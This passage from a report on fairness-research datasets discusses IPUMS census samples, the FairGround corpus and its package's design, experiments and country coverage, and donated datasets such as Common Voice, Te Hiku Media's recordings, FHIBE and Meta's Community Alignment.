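| South Africa | 5 censuses and surveys | 1996 to 2016 |

One weakness of these samples is their age. Pakistan's latest is only four years newer than Adult. New samples also arrive slowly. IPUMS staff explain in *2020 / 2021 Census round availability* that, of the latest round of censuses they plan to release in 2026, only the Philippine one dates from 2020 or 2021.

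However, the samples are large. *New Variables! IPUMS International Fall 2025 Data Release* (Lovaton Davila, 2025) reports that 57% of the census samples contain 10% of the population. The typical method is to sort households by location and take one in ten. In a country of 50 million people, a minority of 0.2% has 100,000 members, and a 10% sample would include about 10,000 of them. That is enough to estimate error rates precisely, whereas COMPAS has only eight Native American defendants without a new arrest, which is too few.

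According to IPUMS, most of the census samples also cover topics such as religion, disability, occupation and income, although the questions vary by census. The standard fairness datasets have no religion column, so these samples could fill gaps in attributes as well as geography.

### How harmonization works

Each census has its own codes. One country might use 1 for "married" and another 1 for "single". IPUMS staff build a table for each variable that translates every country's codes into a common set, a process called harmonization. As IPUMS's *Harmonization* explains, the common codes have several digits. The first is comparable across all samples, and later digits add detail that only some countries record. For marital status, this might look as follows, with invented code numbers:

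| Code | Meaning | Where the detail is available |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | In a marriage or other union | All samples |
| 21 | Married | Samples that separate marriage from informal unions |
| 22 | In an informal union | The same samples |
| 211 | In a monogamous marriage | A few samples |
| 212 | In a polygamous marriage | A few samples, such as Kenya's |

A researcher who studies only Kenya can use all three digits of the marital status code and measure how a model treats women in polygamous marriages. A researcher who compares Kenya with Brazil has to use only the first digit, which puts a Kenyan woman in a polygamous marriage and a Brazilian woman in an informal union in the same group. Comparing more countries therefore tends to require coarser groups.

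This approach works less well for race. The IPUMS race variable covers only 17 countries and territories, and "White" is the only category available in all of them. IPUMS advises caution when comparing race between countries because societies define it differently. Many other samples have variables for ethnicity, but a researcher would have to decide separately for each country which groups to compare.

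IPUMS also fills in some missing or inconsistent answers, partly by copying values from similar records. If those records come mostly from a majority group, this could hide some of the differences that fairness researchers look for. A flag marks the altered values, so researchers can repeat their analysis without them.

### Why a fairness package can't include the files

The licence for IPUMS International data rules out a package that works exactly like Folktables. Under IPUMS's *Terms of Use*, users may not share the data, and every member of a research team must apply for their own licence. Users may use the data only for teaching and scholarly research, and must destroy it if they can't keep it secure. Penalties for violations include loss of access and legal action.

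These terms prevent a researcher from uploading a cleaned Kenyan table to UCI or adding it to a fairness toolkit. They also make results harder to check, since researchers can't publish the data with their paper. IPUMS is less strict with its extracts from the Current Population Survey, the source of the Adult dataset, and lets researchers publish a subset if a journal requires it. The terms for the Kenyan census sample also prohibit commercial use, so a bank in Nairobi can't use it to test its own credit model.

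A package could instead include instructions for getting the data, with a list of samples and variables and code to clean them and define the task. Each user would register and order the same extract. CSDE (2026), a population research centre at the University of Washington, reports that users can now order data from another IPUMS collection, on health surveys, through programs in R and Python. Such a package would still be less convenient than Folktables, because IPUMS has to approve each user.

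One IPUMS International sample, from the Dutch census of 2001, is already a fairness dataset. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Pessach and Shmueli, 2020) cites IPUMS as the source of the data. Fairness researchers use a prepared table of 60,420 people from that census to predict occupation, and it is one of the 15 entries in the overview by Le Quy and colleagues. Researchers have been willing to use foreign census data once someone has turned it into a benchmark.

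### Whether the results differ from American ones

Few fairness papers from 2025 and 2026 run the same experiment on American and foreign official data. An exception is *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), which tests methods that remove information about a protected attribute from the features before a model makes its predictions. These are the results for one method on Adult and the Dutch census, averaged over three runs:

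| | Adult, ordinary training | Adult, information removed | Dutch census, ordinary training | Dutch census, information removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Demographic parity difference | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Gap in error rates | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Gap in positive predictive value | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.63 |

AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random person with the outcome higher than a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

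In both countries, the method nearly removes the demographic parity difference but makes the model less accurate and widens the other two gaps. The size of the effect differs greatly. On Adult, the gap in error rates grows by less than half, while on the Dutch data it grows from almost nothing to 31 points. A researcher who saw only the Adult results might accept the trade-off, but it would be much harder to defend after seeing the Dutch results.

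The comparison covers one method and two datasets, which also differ in target and year. The Netherlands is another rich Western country, so the comparison is not evidence of what would happen in Kenya or Bangladesh.

The 2026 papers on ENEM and the Ethiopian survey give even less evidence about the effect of place. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* tests its method on ENEM, COMPAS and American credit scores, so any difference between the results could come from the subject matter rather than the country. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* uses the Ethiopian data to simulate cash transfers. Neither paper was designed to compare countries.

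Designing a dataset that covers several countries is difficult because countries measure the same thing differently. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (2023) examines how models that estimate poverty from satellite images treat urban and rural areas in ten countries. It uses household income for the United States, an index of household possessions for Mexico, and estimated consumption for India. It rescales the figures within each country to put them on a common scale, but an index of possessions still measures something different from income. Different measures could therefore be part of the reason a model is less fair in one country than another.

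### Who is missing from official data

Official samples represent a population better than data on one bank's customers, but governments decide whom to count and how to classify them. According to the catalogue of the International Household Survey Network (IHSN), a Malaysian census covered foreigners only if they had stayed, or intended to stay, for at least six months in the census year. The census data therefore exclude migrant workers on shorter stays.

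Censuses also differ in where they count people. Lovaton Davila reports that 45% of the census samples in IPUMS International come from censuses that counted usual residents, 38% from censuses that counted whoever was present, and 17% from censuses that did both. Suppose a seasonal worker lives in country A but is in country B on both census nights. If A counts only people who are present and B counts only its usual residents, the worker appears in neither census.

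The Colombian poverty estimates have similar gaps. They cover 24 of Colombia's 32 departments and combine Roma people with two Afro-Colombian communities, the Raizal and the Palenquero, in one category.

Official data also lacks most of the decisions that fairness researchers want to study. Censuses may record people's jobs, education and income, so they can provide equivalents of Adult or Folktables for dozens of countries. They don't record whether a bank refused someone a loan, an employer rejected their application or a judge kept them in jail. Replacing German Credit or COMPAS with data from Kenya would require records from Kenyan lenders and courts.

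## FairGround: a versioned corpus open to new datasets

Before fairness researchers can use a foreign census or exam file, someone must define a target, mark the protected attributes and choose which file to load. FairGround does this once for many datasets so others don't have to. Simson and colleagues released it in October 2025 as a corpus of 44 annotated tables with a Python package that loads them, and invited other researchers to add more. It makes existing data much easier to use carefully, but so far it has hardly widened the range of people the data describes.

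### From a survey's list to 44 files

Simson and colleagues started the corpus from the survey by Fabris and colleagues. They took the 37 tabular datasets that the surveyed papers had used for classification (predicting which category a person falls into) and added Folktables, because it was popular and addressed Adult's flaws. A dataset that no fairness paper had used therefore could not enter the first release, even if it covered a neglected country well.

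They then dropped 11 datasets that were not freely available. They dropped another 18 because they couldn't recreate the file or because it did not suit a standard fairness experiment, which needs features, a target and at least one protected attribute. Subtracting 29 from 38 leaves nine datasets, not 44, because these counts mix names with files. The 18 are files that share eight names:

| Excluded data | Files | Reason |
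|---|---|---|
| Polls on the 2016 US presidential election | 2 | No protected attributes |
| US cancer cases and deaths | 3 | Totals for states, not records of people |
| Doses of warfarin, a blood thinner | 4 | No demographic columns |
| Other versions of COMPAS | 4 | Unclear processing, or no use in ProPublica's analysis |
| Credit scores from 2003 | 2 | Totals by score and race; unclear second version |
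| Footballers in the video game FIFA 20 | 1 | Unclear target and protected attributes |
| Pima Diabetes | 1 | Unclear protected attributes |
| An extract from the 1990 US census | 1 | Unclear prediction task |

COMPAS stayed in the corpus with three other files. Names that survived could also bring in several files each, and Folktables alone has ten.

These rules exclude the Pima file, which describes women aged 21 or older from a Native American community in Arizona. Everyone in it has the same sex and comes from the same community, so it has no second group for comparison on either attribute. Leaving it out is sensible in a corpus for comparing debiasing methods, but the same rules will rarely admit a table about a single neglected group.

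### What each entry records

Every file has its own identifier. For example, the four Bank Marketing files are `bank`, `bank_full`, `bank_additional` and `bank_additional_full`, so readers can tell which one a paper used if it gives the identifier. Another column links the four to a common name.

Two of the researchers, with assistants, filled in 35 columns for each file, and a third checked a random subset. The columns cover the country, the licence, the download address, the protected attributes, the usual features and the target. One column gives the years the data describes and another gives the year of its last update. These dates can be decades apart. For example, South German Credit came out in 2019 but describes loans from the 1970s.

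The annotators also marked which value of the target is good for the person concerned. This is easy for a loan but harder for Bank Marketing, where a positive prediction may lead to a sales call. Simson and colleagues claim only that writing their choices down makes them visible, not that the choices are definitive.

The package calculates another 27 features from the data itself, including base rates, the share of missing values and the sizes of groups. One of these is the Gini-Simpson index, the probability that two people picked at random belong to different groups:

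index = 1 − (sum of p²),

where p is each group's share of the data. The package calculates it after merging the groups into two, which can hide a small group. Suppose a table is 60% White, 20% Black, 15% Asian and 5% Native American. After merging, the shares are 60% and 40%, and the index is 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48. A perfectly even split would give 0.5, so the table looks well balanced. The package does record the original number of groups, which is the only hint that one of them might be tiny.

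### Loading, transforming and splitting the data

FairML Datasets' *Getting Started*, the guide to the package, describes a pipeline that researchers can leave after any step:

1. The researcher gives an identifier. The package downloads the file from its original source, unpacks it and applies any special processing, which produces the "prepared" table.
2. The package transforms the table, for example by filling in missing values and reducing the target to two values.
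3. It splits the rows into training and test sets, with a third set for tuning if the researcher wants one.

The defaults in the second step decide who stays in the data and in which group:

| Choice | Default | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Columns | Commonly used features, protected attributes and the target | All columns |
| Missing values | The median for numbers, a placeholder for categories | Delete the rows or the columns |
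| Protected attributes | Separate, with their original groups | One combined attribute, or a majority and a minority |
| Columns with over 200 categories | Merge the rarest | Keep all |

Filling in missing values keeps people whom AIF360's standard preparation deletes, but it gives them invented answers. Suppose 30 people in a group work 20 hours a week but left the question on working hours blank. Filling those blanks with the median for the whole table, say 40 hours, would record all 30 as full-time workers.

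Many debiasing methods accept only two groups, so the package also has a "binarized" format, which merges each protected attribute into a majority and a minority by default. This suits American data better than data from some other countries. In South Africa, for example, the majority is Black, and the minority would combine White people with the much poorer groups that the census calls Coloured and Indian/Asian. The numbers here are invented:

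| | Applicants | Approved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 800 | 240 | 30% |
| White | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| Coloured and Indian/Asian | 120 | 48 | 40% |
| "Minority" (the last two rows together with White) | 200 | 112 | 56% |

The merged groups differ by 26 points, but White and Black applicants differ by 50. A contributor of South African data would need to override the default.

### What a release number guarantees

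Versioning works well for the code. Release 0.2.5 of the Python package, FairML Datasets, has a tag that points to one exact state of the source code. Its download page lists a hash for each file, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents that changes if even one character changes. Simson and colleagues also archive releases on Zenodo, a public research archive that gives each deposit a permanent identifier.

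The release does not contain the datasets, since some of their licences restrict redistribution. It therefore fixes some parts of an experiment and leaves others open:

| Part of an experiment | Does the release number fix it? |
|---|---|
| Identifiers and annotations | Yes |
| Processing code and default settings | Yes |
| The list of datasets in each ready-made collection | Yes |
| The contents of the source file | No |
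| The versions of other software, such as scikit-learn | Not by itself |

Suppose a researcher loads a table in March, the source corrects a few outcomes in June, and a colleague repeats the experiment with the same release in September. Both use the same identifier, code and settings, but their data differ. A deleted file would have caused an error message, but the correction causes none. For a small group, even one corrected outcome can noticeably change the true positive rate.

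A check for silent changes would be simple:

1. When annotators add a dataset, they store the hash of the source file.
2. Each time a user downloads the file, the package calculates the hash again.
3. If the two differ, the package warns the user.

None of the 35 annotated columns contains such a hash, though other research fields already use such hashes. For example, Mirdata, a Python library for music datasets, has contributors generate a checksum for each file they list, for the same purpose.

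The licences for 32 of the 44 files allow Simson and colleagues to release prepared and binarized copies, which researchers can go back to. The other 12 include all three COMPAS files, the Dutch census table and the American mortgage data (HMDA), which is still being collected. Until the package checks hashes, a paper that uses any of these 12 should give the release number, the identifier, the download date and the file's hash.

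By default, the FairML Datasets code leaves out files marked as large when a user asks for the full list of datasets. A paper that reports results on "all FairGround datasets" may therefore cover fewer than 44.

### An earlier suite and a general repository

Before FairGround, Hirzel and Feffer (2023) also tried to make more fairness datasets easy to load. Their paper, *A Suite of Fairness Datasets for Tabular Classification*, introduced 20 functions that each fetch one dataset with its favourable outcomes and protected attributes. The functions are part of Lale, an open-source machine learning library from IBM. Hirzel and Feffer kept the processing to a minimum because it affects fairness and is hard to undo. They hoped future papers would test debiasing methods on at least 20 datasets.

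Their functions download 15 of the datasets from OpenML. Users have to download the other five by hand, following printed instructions. OpenML stores the files itself and gives each upload a number, which addresses the problem that FairGround leaves open. A corrected table gets a new number, and the old table remains available. Lale's code for fetching other OpenML datasets requests files by number and records each file's row count. But OpenML has thousands of datasets and, as Hirzel and Feffer point out, doesn't identify which are relevant to fairness or which columns are protected attributes.

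A stable copy also preserves mistakes. Hirzel and Feffer explain their metadata with the OpenML copy of German Credit, which still had the old labels four years after the correction. The metadata lists three "male" categories of the personal status column as the privileged group, although one of them also contains women.

Sixteen of the 20 datasets are also in FairGround, yet the same name often leads to a different number of rows:

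| Dataset | Hirzel and Feffer | FairGround |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing (`bank_full`) | 45,211 | 45,211 |
| COMPAS, any new offence | 6,172 | 6,172 |
| COMPAS, violent offences | 4,020 | 4,743 |
| Adult | 48,842 | 32,560 |
| Law School | 20,800 | 22,407 or 18,692 |
| Medical spending survey (MEPS), panel 19 | 16,578 | 15,830 |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 1,993 |

Adult has the largest difference. UCI distributes it as a training file of 32,561 people and a test file of 16,281, and FairGround apparently loads only the training file, minus one person. Communities and Crime is also one row short, perhaps because the software reads the first row of some files as column names. FairGround's COMPAS file on violent recidivism is probably the version from before ProPublica's filters, although its main two-year file is filtered.

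Anyone comparing a new FairGround result with an old one from another toolkit should check the row counts first, because a missing third of the Adult dataset might matter, even though a single lost row hardly does. Both suites publish their row counts.

### The experiment with 5,440 models

Simson and colleagues used the corpus to test how much the choice of dataset affects comparisons between debiasing methods. They paired each dataset with its protected attributes, both individually and combined. A dataset with sex and age, for instance, gives three combinations: sex, age, and the two together. For datasets with four or more attributes, they used each attribute only on its own. In total, this produced 136 combinations.

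They ran seven debiasing methods on each combination:

| Method | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Learning fair representations (LFR) | Before training | Rewrites the data to hide group membership |
| Disparate impact remover | Before training | Adjusts features so that their distributions match across groups |
| Adversarial debiasing | During training | Penalises the model if a second model can guess the group from its predictions |
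| Meta-algorithm | During training | Looks for an accurate model within a limit on a chosen fairness metric |
| GerryFair | During training | Limits differences across many overlapping subgroups |
| Grid search | During training | Trains many models with different penalties and picks a compromise |
| Group-specific thresholds | After training | Sets a separate cut-off for each group |

The eighth model type was the baseline, an ordinary logistic regression. With five random seeds, each with its own train/test split, the total was 136 × 8 × 5 = 5,440 models. The paper's tables list the last fairness method as "CalibratedEqOdds", the name of a different method in AIF360, so a reader would need to check the code to know which one was used.

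They scored each model on two measures of predictive performance, F1 score and balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates), and two measures of fairness, demographic parity difference and equalized odds difference. The important score is the change from the baseline. If a method reduces the baseline's demographic parity difference from 0.18 to 0.05, the change is −0.13.

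The printed formula for the equalized odds difference, as noted earlier, leaves out false positive rates. This can reverse a ranking, as two invented methods show:

| | True positive rates, groups A and B | False positive rates, groups A and B | Printed formula | Larger of the two gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 80%, 78% | 20%, 40% | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Method 2 | 80%, 74% | 20%, 22% | 0.06 | 0.06 |

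Method 1 scores better under the printed formula, although it wrongly approves people in group B twice as often as people in group A. If the experiment's code follows the formula, the results don't measure false positive rates.

A large share of the scores moved by no more than 0.01, so on many combinations the methods made almost no difference. Where they did make a difference, better fairness often came with worse predictions. The rankings were unstable, although LFR, grid search and adversarial debiasing tended to do well. LFR sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

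Simson and colleagues found that proxies for the protected attribute mattered for every method, while a difference in base rates between groups was critical for some and negligible for others. Adversarial debiasing depended more on column types, such as the share of columns with yes-or-no answers.

The instability is good evidence against choosing a method based on a test on one or two datasets, but the 136 combinations amount to far fewer than 136 independent tests. Many include the same people, since the five Folktables tasks appear in two sizes each and German Credit appears four times. The experiment also used the binarized data throughout, so GerryFair, which is designed to protect many overlapping subgroups, was tested with only two groups, and no result covers a small group on its own.

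### Choosing datasets on which methods behave differently

Few researchers have the computing time to test a new method on everything, so FairGround includes smaller collections. Simson and colleagues looked for combinations on which debiasing methods behave as differently as possible. They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, the same measure that compared rankings on Bank Marketing. Here r_ab is the correlation between the changes that the methods cause on combinations a and b. The algorithm works as follows:

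1. For each combination a, calculate its average correlation with the other M − 1 combinations, (sum of r_ab over all b other than a) / (M − 1). Put the one with the lowest average into the collection C.
2. Remove all other combinations that use the same file.
3. For each remaining combination j, calculate its average correlation with the members of C, (sum of r_ij over all i in C) / |C|, where |C| is the number of members.
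4. Add the combination with the lowest average and go back to step 2. Stop when the collection reaches a chosen size k, or when no remaining average is below a limit τ.

Take three combinations from different files, with these invented correlations:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 |
| C | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |

The average correlations are (0.6 − 0.2)/2 = 0.2 for A, (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35 for B and (−0.2 + 0.1)/2 = −0.05 for C. The algorithm selects C first because its average is the lowest. It then selects A, because A's correlation with C is −0.2 and B's is 0.1. With τ = 0 it stops there, because B's average correlation with A and C is 0.35, which is above τ.

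If A and C were American tables and B came from Kenya, the collection would be entirely American, because the algorithm selects datasets only by how the methods behave. The collections drawn from the real corpus are also mostly American. In the five-entry collection, four datasets are American: two Folktables tasks, HMDA and New York's stop-and-frisk data. The fifth, on heart disease, has a label that includes the United States. Of the 22 entries in the larger collection, 15 (68%) are American, compared with 57% of the whole corpus. The larger collection also includes three versions each of German Credit and COMPAS, because step 2 removes only combinations from the same file.

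A low correlation can also come from noise. The heart disease file, the second one chosen, has 303 patients. A 30% test set would contain about 91 of them, so a few predictions could change the order of the methods. The algorithm can't distinguish a dataset on which methods really behave differently from one whose results are mostly random.

To show that the collections are useful, Simson and colleagues checked which methods ever come first. On Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, three of the seven methods never do on either fairness metric. On the 32 permissively licensed datasets, all seven come first at least once on each metric. But more datasets give each method more chances to come first, so it is fairer to compare collections of equal size. In the smallest permissively licensed collection, which has five datasets, one method never comes first on one of the two metrics. Of two five-dataset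 collections based on other researchers' comparisons, one has one method that never comes first on either metric, and the other has two. The advantage is modest, and Simson and colleagues had picked their datasets using the same results.

### Ten entries and about six countries

Simson and colleagues also built three collections, each limited to one dataset per country. FairML Datasets' *Collections* shows that the collections are fixed lists in the code. The smallest has the first five entries below, the next adds the sixth, and the largest has all ten.

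| | Dataset | Country label | Rows | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Folktables, public insurance | United States | 1,138,289 | Race |
| 2 | Heart disease | Hungary, Switzerland, United States | 303 | Sex |
| 3 | Dutch census | Netherlands | 60,420 | Age and citizenship |
| 4 | Credit card clients | Taiwan | 30,000 | Sex |
| 5 | German Credit | Germany | 1,000 | Age |
| 6 | Student performance | Portugal | 395 | Sex |
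| 7 | Arrhythmia | Turkey | 451 | Sex |
| 8 | Nursery | Slovenia | 12,960 | Family finances and parents' occupation |
| 9 | Synthetic data | None | 6,400 | An invented attribute |
| 10 | Drug consumption | World | 1,885 | Ethnicity |

The United States is in the first two labels, so even the smallest collection does not strictly follow the rule. The overlap may be larger than the label suggests, because the heart disease data consists of separate files from several hospitals. The file from Cleveland, Ohio, has exactly 303 patients and is probably the one in FairGround. It contains no patients from the Hungarian or Swiss hospitals.

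The Slovenian entry comes from a decision model that officials in Ljubljana used in the 1980s to rank nursery school applications. It lists every possible application once, with the model's answer, rather than the applications families actually submitted. The eight features have 3, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 3 and 3 possible values, which gives 12,960 rows. Researchers can use the data to study the model's rules, but not to estimate how many poor families applied or how often officials rejected them, because each combination of answers appears exactly once.

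The "World" entry is a drug survey of 1,885 people, 85% of whom lived in the United Kingdom (1,044) or the United States (557). Without the synthetic, Slovenian and worldwide entries, the ten datasets cover real people from about six countries: the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Germany, Portugal and Turkey. Two of the non-American files have fewer than 500 rows.

Each country's data also covers a different subject, so, as with ENEM and Adult, a difference in results can't be attributed to the country. The collections are still better than the usual three tables for testing whether a method breaks easily.

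### How a new dataset could get in

Simson and colleagues acknowledge the geographic and demographic gaps and encourage contributions of new datasets to close them. The FairGround website calls the 44 datasets the "initial release". But the paper does not describe how to submit a dataset, who reviews it or what standard it has to meet. The package's introduction explains how to format code and run tests, but not how to propose a dataset. The package still had 44 datasets in June 2026, so no contribution had enlarged the corpus by then.

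Other projects have clearer rules. *Contributing to Capstone Datasets*, from the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS), covers a catalogue of datasets for student projects. Anyone can propose a dataset by opening an issue on the project's GitHub page. Each dataset needs a licence that allows educational use, relevance to African contexts, a stable source and enough documentation. *Creating a new dataset*, a guide for a corpus in another field, goes further on versioning. An administrator reviews each proposal, creates a separate repository for the dataset, turns on Zenodo archiving and checks that automatic tests pass.

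Criminal Justice Datasheets, a community website that documents datasets about courts and policing, accepts edits and new datasets from anyone and credits contributors. It also lists work that uses each dataset, but for COMPAS it includes only work that examines the data itself, because too many papers use COMPAS as a benchmark to list them all.

FairGround's annotation columns give a fair idea of what a contributor would have to supply. For the 2020 edition of ENEM, the Brazilian school exam, the work might look like this:

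1. Give the address of the file on the Brazilian government's site, with its format and instructions for unpacking it.
2. Record the country, the year and the licence.
3. Name the protected attributes (race, sex and age range), the features and a target, such as whether the humanities score is above a certain cut-off, and mark which result is good for the student.
4. Write the processing code. The published cleaning removes most of the rows, so a careful contributor would add the cleaned and uncleaned tables as separate variants.

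The licence's ban on distributing altered files wouldn't be an obstacle, since the package would download the original and alter it on the user's computer. The bigger risk is that the government replaces the file, a change the package cannot detect.

Other candidates from earlier in this report would do less well:

| Candidate | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Kenyan census sample from IPUMS | Users must register and can't share the file, and FairGround excluded datasets with restricted access |
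| Scores from the 2009 Indian engineering entrance exam | Researchers have passed copies around, so a contributor would need a stable source |
| Decisions by Kenyan lenders, including rejected applicants | No known public file |

A researcher with access to the Kenyan census sample could still run it through the FairML Datasets pipeline without publishing it, because the code accepts a user's own table of annotations in place of the built-in one. Others with their own IPUMS licence could repeat the work if the researcher shared the annotations and code.

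### What contributions cannot supply

Some gaps in FairGround can be filled without new data. None of the combinations in its ready-made collections uses disability as the protected attribute, but users can set any column as the protected attribute, including the disability column in Folktables.

Contributions could also bring in public files that fairness researchers have overlooked, such as ENEM or household surveys from Latin America. This would improve geographic coverage more than any change to the software. Researchers keep returning to Adult because it has earlier results to compare against, and the first paper to use a new file would have none. A ready-made pipeline makes the comparison easier, because anyone can run all the older methods on a new dataset, but reviewers may still ask for results on the familiar datasets.

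FairGround keeps the familiar datasets, mostly for comparability. The FairML Datasets documentation describes warnings on datasets with known problems and recommends against using those datasets unless a study needs them. It's too early to say whether the warnings will change which datasets researchers choose.

There is no public data to annotate on rejected loan applicants in Kenya, or on bank customers whose records include their religion. Synthetic rows would not help, because whoever generates them has to decide in advance how often a bank rejects each group, which is what the researcher wants to find out. Simson and colleagues call for new data from outside the WEIRD countries, collected with care for the people in it. That data has to come from institutions willing to open their records or from people willing to describe themselves.

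## Data given by the people it describes

Data donation, in which people give data about themselves to a shared collection, has produced large datasets of speech and photographs but very few of the tables that fairness research depends on. Four prominent collections, Mozilla's Common Voice, Te Hiku Media's Māori recordings, Sony's FHIBE and Meta's Community Alignment, hold recordings, photographs or opinions about text. None is tabular or includes an outcome such as a repaid loan. They still provide evidence about who takes part, what participants agree to, and what happens when someone changes their mind.

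### Common Voice and its volunteers

Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, runs Common Voice to collect recordings for training speech-to-text software. Volunteers read sentences aloud on a website, and other volunteers listen and vote on whether the words match the text. According to Mozilla Common Voice, adding a language starts with a request, and recording begins once the website is available in that language and there are sentences to read.

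Mozilla Common Voice publishes a numbered release every three months. According to its *Release live* (2025), version 24.0, from December 2025, had 38,932 hours of recordings in 289 languages, about 3,000 hours more than the previous version. Volunteers had checked and accepted two thirds of the total. According to Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live*, version 26.0, from June 2026, added 598 hours and four languages, and about a quarter of the scripted recordings had not yet been checked.

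The number of hours of speech Mozilla Common Voice has in a language depends more on local campaigns than on how many people speak it. Jahani (2026), in *From Scarcity to Scale*, reports that Pashto, spoken mainly in Afghanistan and Pakistan, grew from 1.49 hours in mid-2023 to 2,768.7 hours in version 24.0. In version 25.0, Mozilla Common Voice lists 3,890.81 hours of Catalan, more than the 3,765.76 hours of English, and 1.65 hours of Afrikaans, from 66 people.

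The speakers within a language are uneven too. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) gives the figures for English, where speakers can choose whether to state their gender:

| Gender the speaker stated | Clips | Share of clips | Speakers | Clips per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 1,114,005 | 43.3% | 18,513 | 60 |
| Female | 457,042 | 17.8% | 5,531 | 83 |
| Non-binary | 401 | 0.02% | 17 | 24 |
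| Transgender | 156 | 0.01% | 11 | 14 |
| Prefer not to say | 1,989 | 0.1% | 42 | 47 |
| Not stated | 1,000,666 | 38.9% | 77,894 | 13 |

Some speakers are counted in more than one row, perhaps because they filled in their profile after making their first recordings. Men recorded 71% of the clips whose speakers stated that they were male or female. Because 39% of all clips have no stated gender, women's share of the total could be anywhere from 18% to 57%.

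Age is also skewed. Among clips with a stated age, 39% come from people in their twenties and about 1% from people aged 70 or over.

The number of clips can also make a group look larger than it is. The English data has 68,091 clips from people with a Scottish accent, but only 267 people recorded them. A few unusual speakers who recorded many clips could therefore change the error rate for Scottish accents.

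### Te Hiku Media's Māori recordings

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted software that could transcribe its archive of spoken Māori. In 2018 it set up a competition in which Māori groups read phrases aloud. According to Karen Hao's 2022 article in *MIT Technology Review*, *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people*, the competition collected 310 hours of speech from about 2,500 people in ten days, an average of about seven minutes each. This was enough to train a first speech recogniser with an accuracy of 86%.

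The campaign probably moved so quickly in large part because Te Hiku is a Māori organisation that contributors already knew, but one campaign isn't enough to separate that effect from the appeal of a competition.

Te Hiku did not release the recordings openly. New Zealand's schools once punished children for speaking Māori, and Te Hiku did not want outside companies to take the language for free and sell it back to its speakers. It also argued that open release mainly helps those with the money and engineers to use the data, which few Māori organisations have.

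The licence for the recordings is named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori word for guardianship, and treats Te Hiku as their guardian rather than their owner. Others need permission to use the recordings, and must respect Māori values, stay within what the contributors agreed to, and pass benefits back to Māori.

Te Hiku's recordings are harder for outside researchers to use. Anyone can download Common Voice and check whether a speech recogniser makes more mistakes for women, but they would have to ask Te Hiku before doing the same with its recordings.

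### FHIBE's paid participants

The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) is a set of photographs for testing whether software that interprets images works equally well for different people. Its developer, Sony AI, says it contains more than 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 people from over 80 countries or areas. Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI* reports that Sony paid the participants, and Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly* reports that they received details of the project and its risks before giving consent.

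Participants in the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) described themselves, so the labels don't depend on a stranger's guess from a photograph. The benchmark also covers cameras and conditions such as lighting (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*). A tester can therefore check whether a gap between groups is partly due to one group's pictures being darker.

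Consent like this is unusual. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, compared FHIBE with 27 image datasets that researchers had used to test fairness. Most contained pictures from the internet or were derived from datasets that did. The creators of seven well-known datasets had withdrawn them, usually without giving a clear reason. Only four of the 27 came with any mention of consent. One of the four is Dollar Street, whose creators explain how they obtained consent but do not give AI development as a purpose.

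FHIBE covers 81 countries but has few people from each, about 25 if its participants were spread evenly. Suppose a face detector finds 20 of the 25 people from one country. By the Wilson formula used earlier for COMPAS, the true rate could be anywhere from 61% to 91%. FHIBE can therefore support comparisons between large groups, such as men and women, but hardly any between individual countries. The researchers describe the work as challenging and expensive, according to Nature Asia (2025), so enlarging the dataset would not be cheap.

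### Payment does not remove the skew

Paying people lets a project choose whom to recruit, but Community Alignment, a dataset from researchers at Meta, shows how difficult it is to solve the volunteer problem even with a generous budget. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes how 3,603 people in five countries compared answers from a language model and chose the one they preferred. A company that supplies workers for such tasks hired them at $28 to $90 an hour.

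Meta's researchers asked the recruiting company for participants who matched each country's users of generative AI by age, gender, education and ethnicity. The company mostly invited such people, but those in some groups were less likely to complete the work. Many people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. The instructions were in English, which probably put off people with less schooling in countries where English isn't the main language.

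The first wave, in April and May 2025, was so skewed that the researchers ran a second one in September and October aimed at the missing groups. They then selected a "balanced" subset in each country, matched by age, gender and ethnicity:

| Country | People in both waves | Men | Aged 18 to 34 | People in balanced subset | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 703 | 56% | 51% | 575 | 82% |
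| France | 505 | 50% | 45% | 225 | 45% |
| India | 1,192 | 69% | 74% | 775 | 65% |
| Italy | 531 | 56% | 48% | 290 | 55% |
| United States | 672 | 55% | 42% | 350 | 52% |

Balancing left out 1,388 people, or 39%. The researchers could not balance education at all and warn against treating the subsets as fully representative.

The targets also limit what "balanced" means. In the Indian subset, 67% of people are under 35 and 6% are 55 or older, because the target was to match India's AI users rather than its population. The ethnic categories for India are Indo-Aryan, Dravidian and other. They don't include caste, so a subset could pass the check without including any Dalits.

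The same project also surveyed 15,000 people about which answers they preferred. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the same five countries, matched to the population by age, gender, education and region. Each person judged only 20 prompts, whereas the typical Community Alignment participant completed 26 conversations of several turns. YouGov's short questionnaire therefore matched the population on education, which the longer task could not. A short questionnaire is also closer to what collecting a table of data about people would require.

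### Withdrawal and reproducibility

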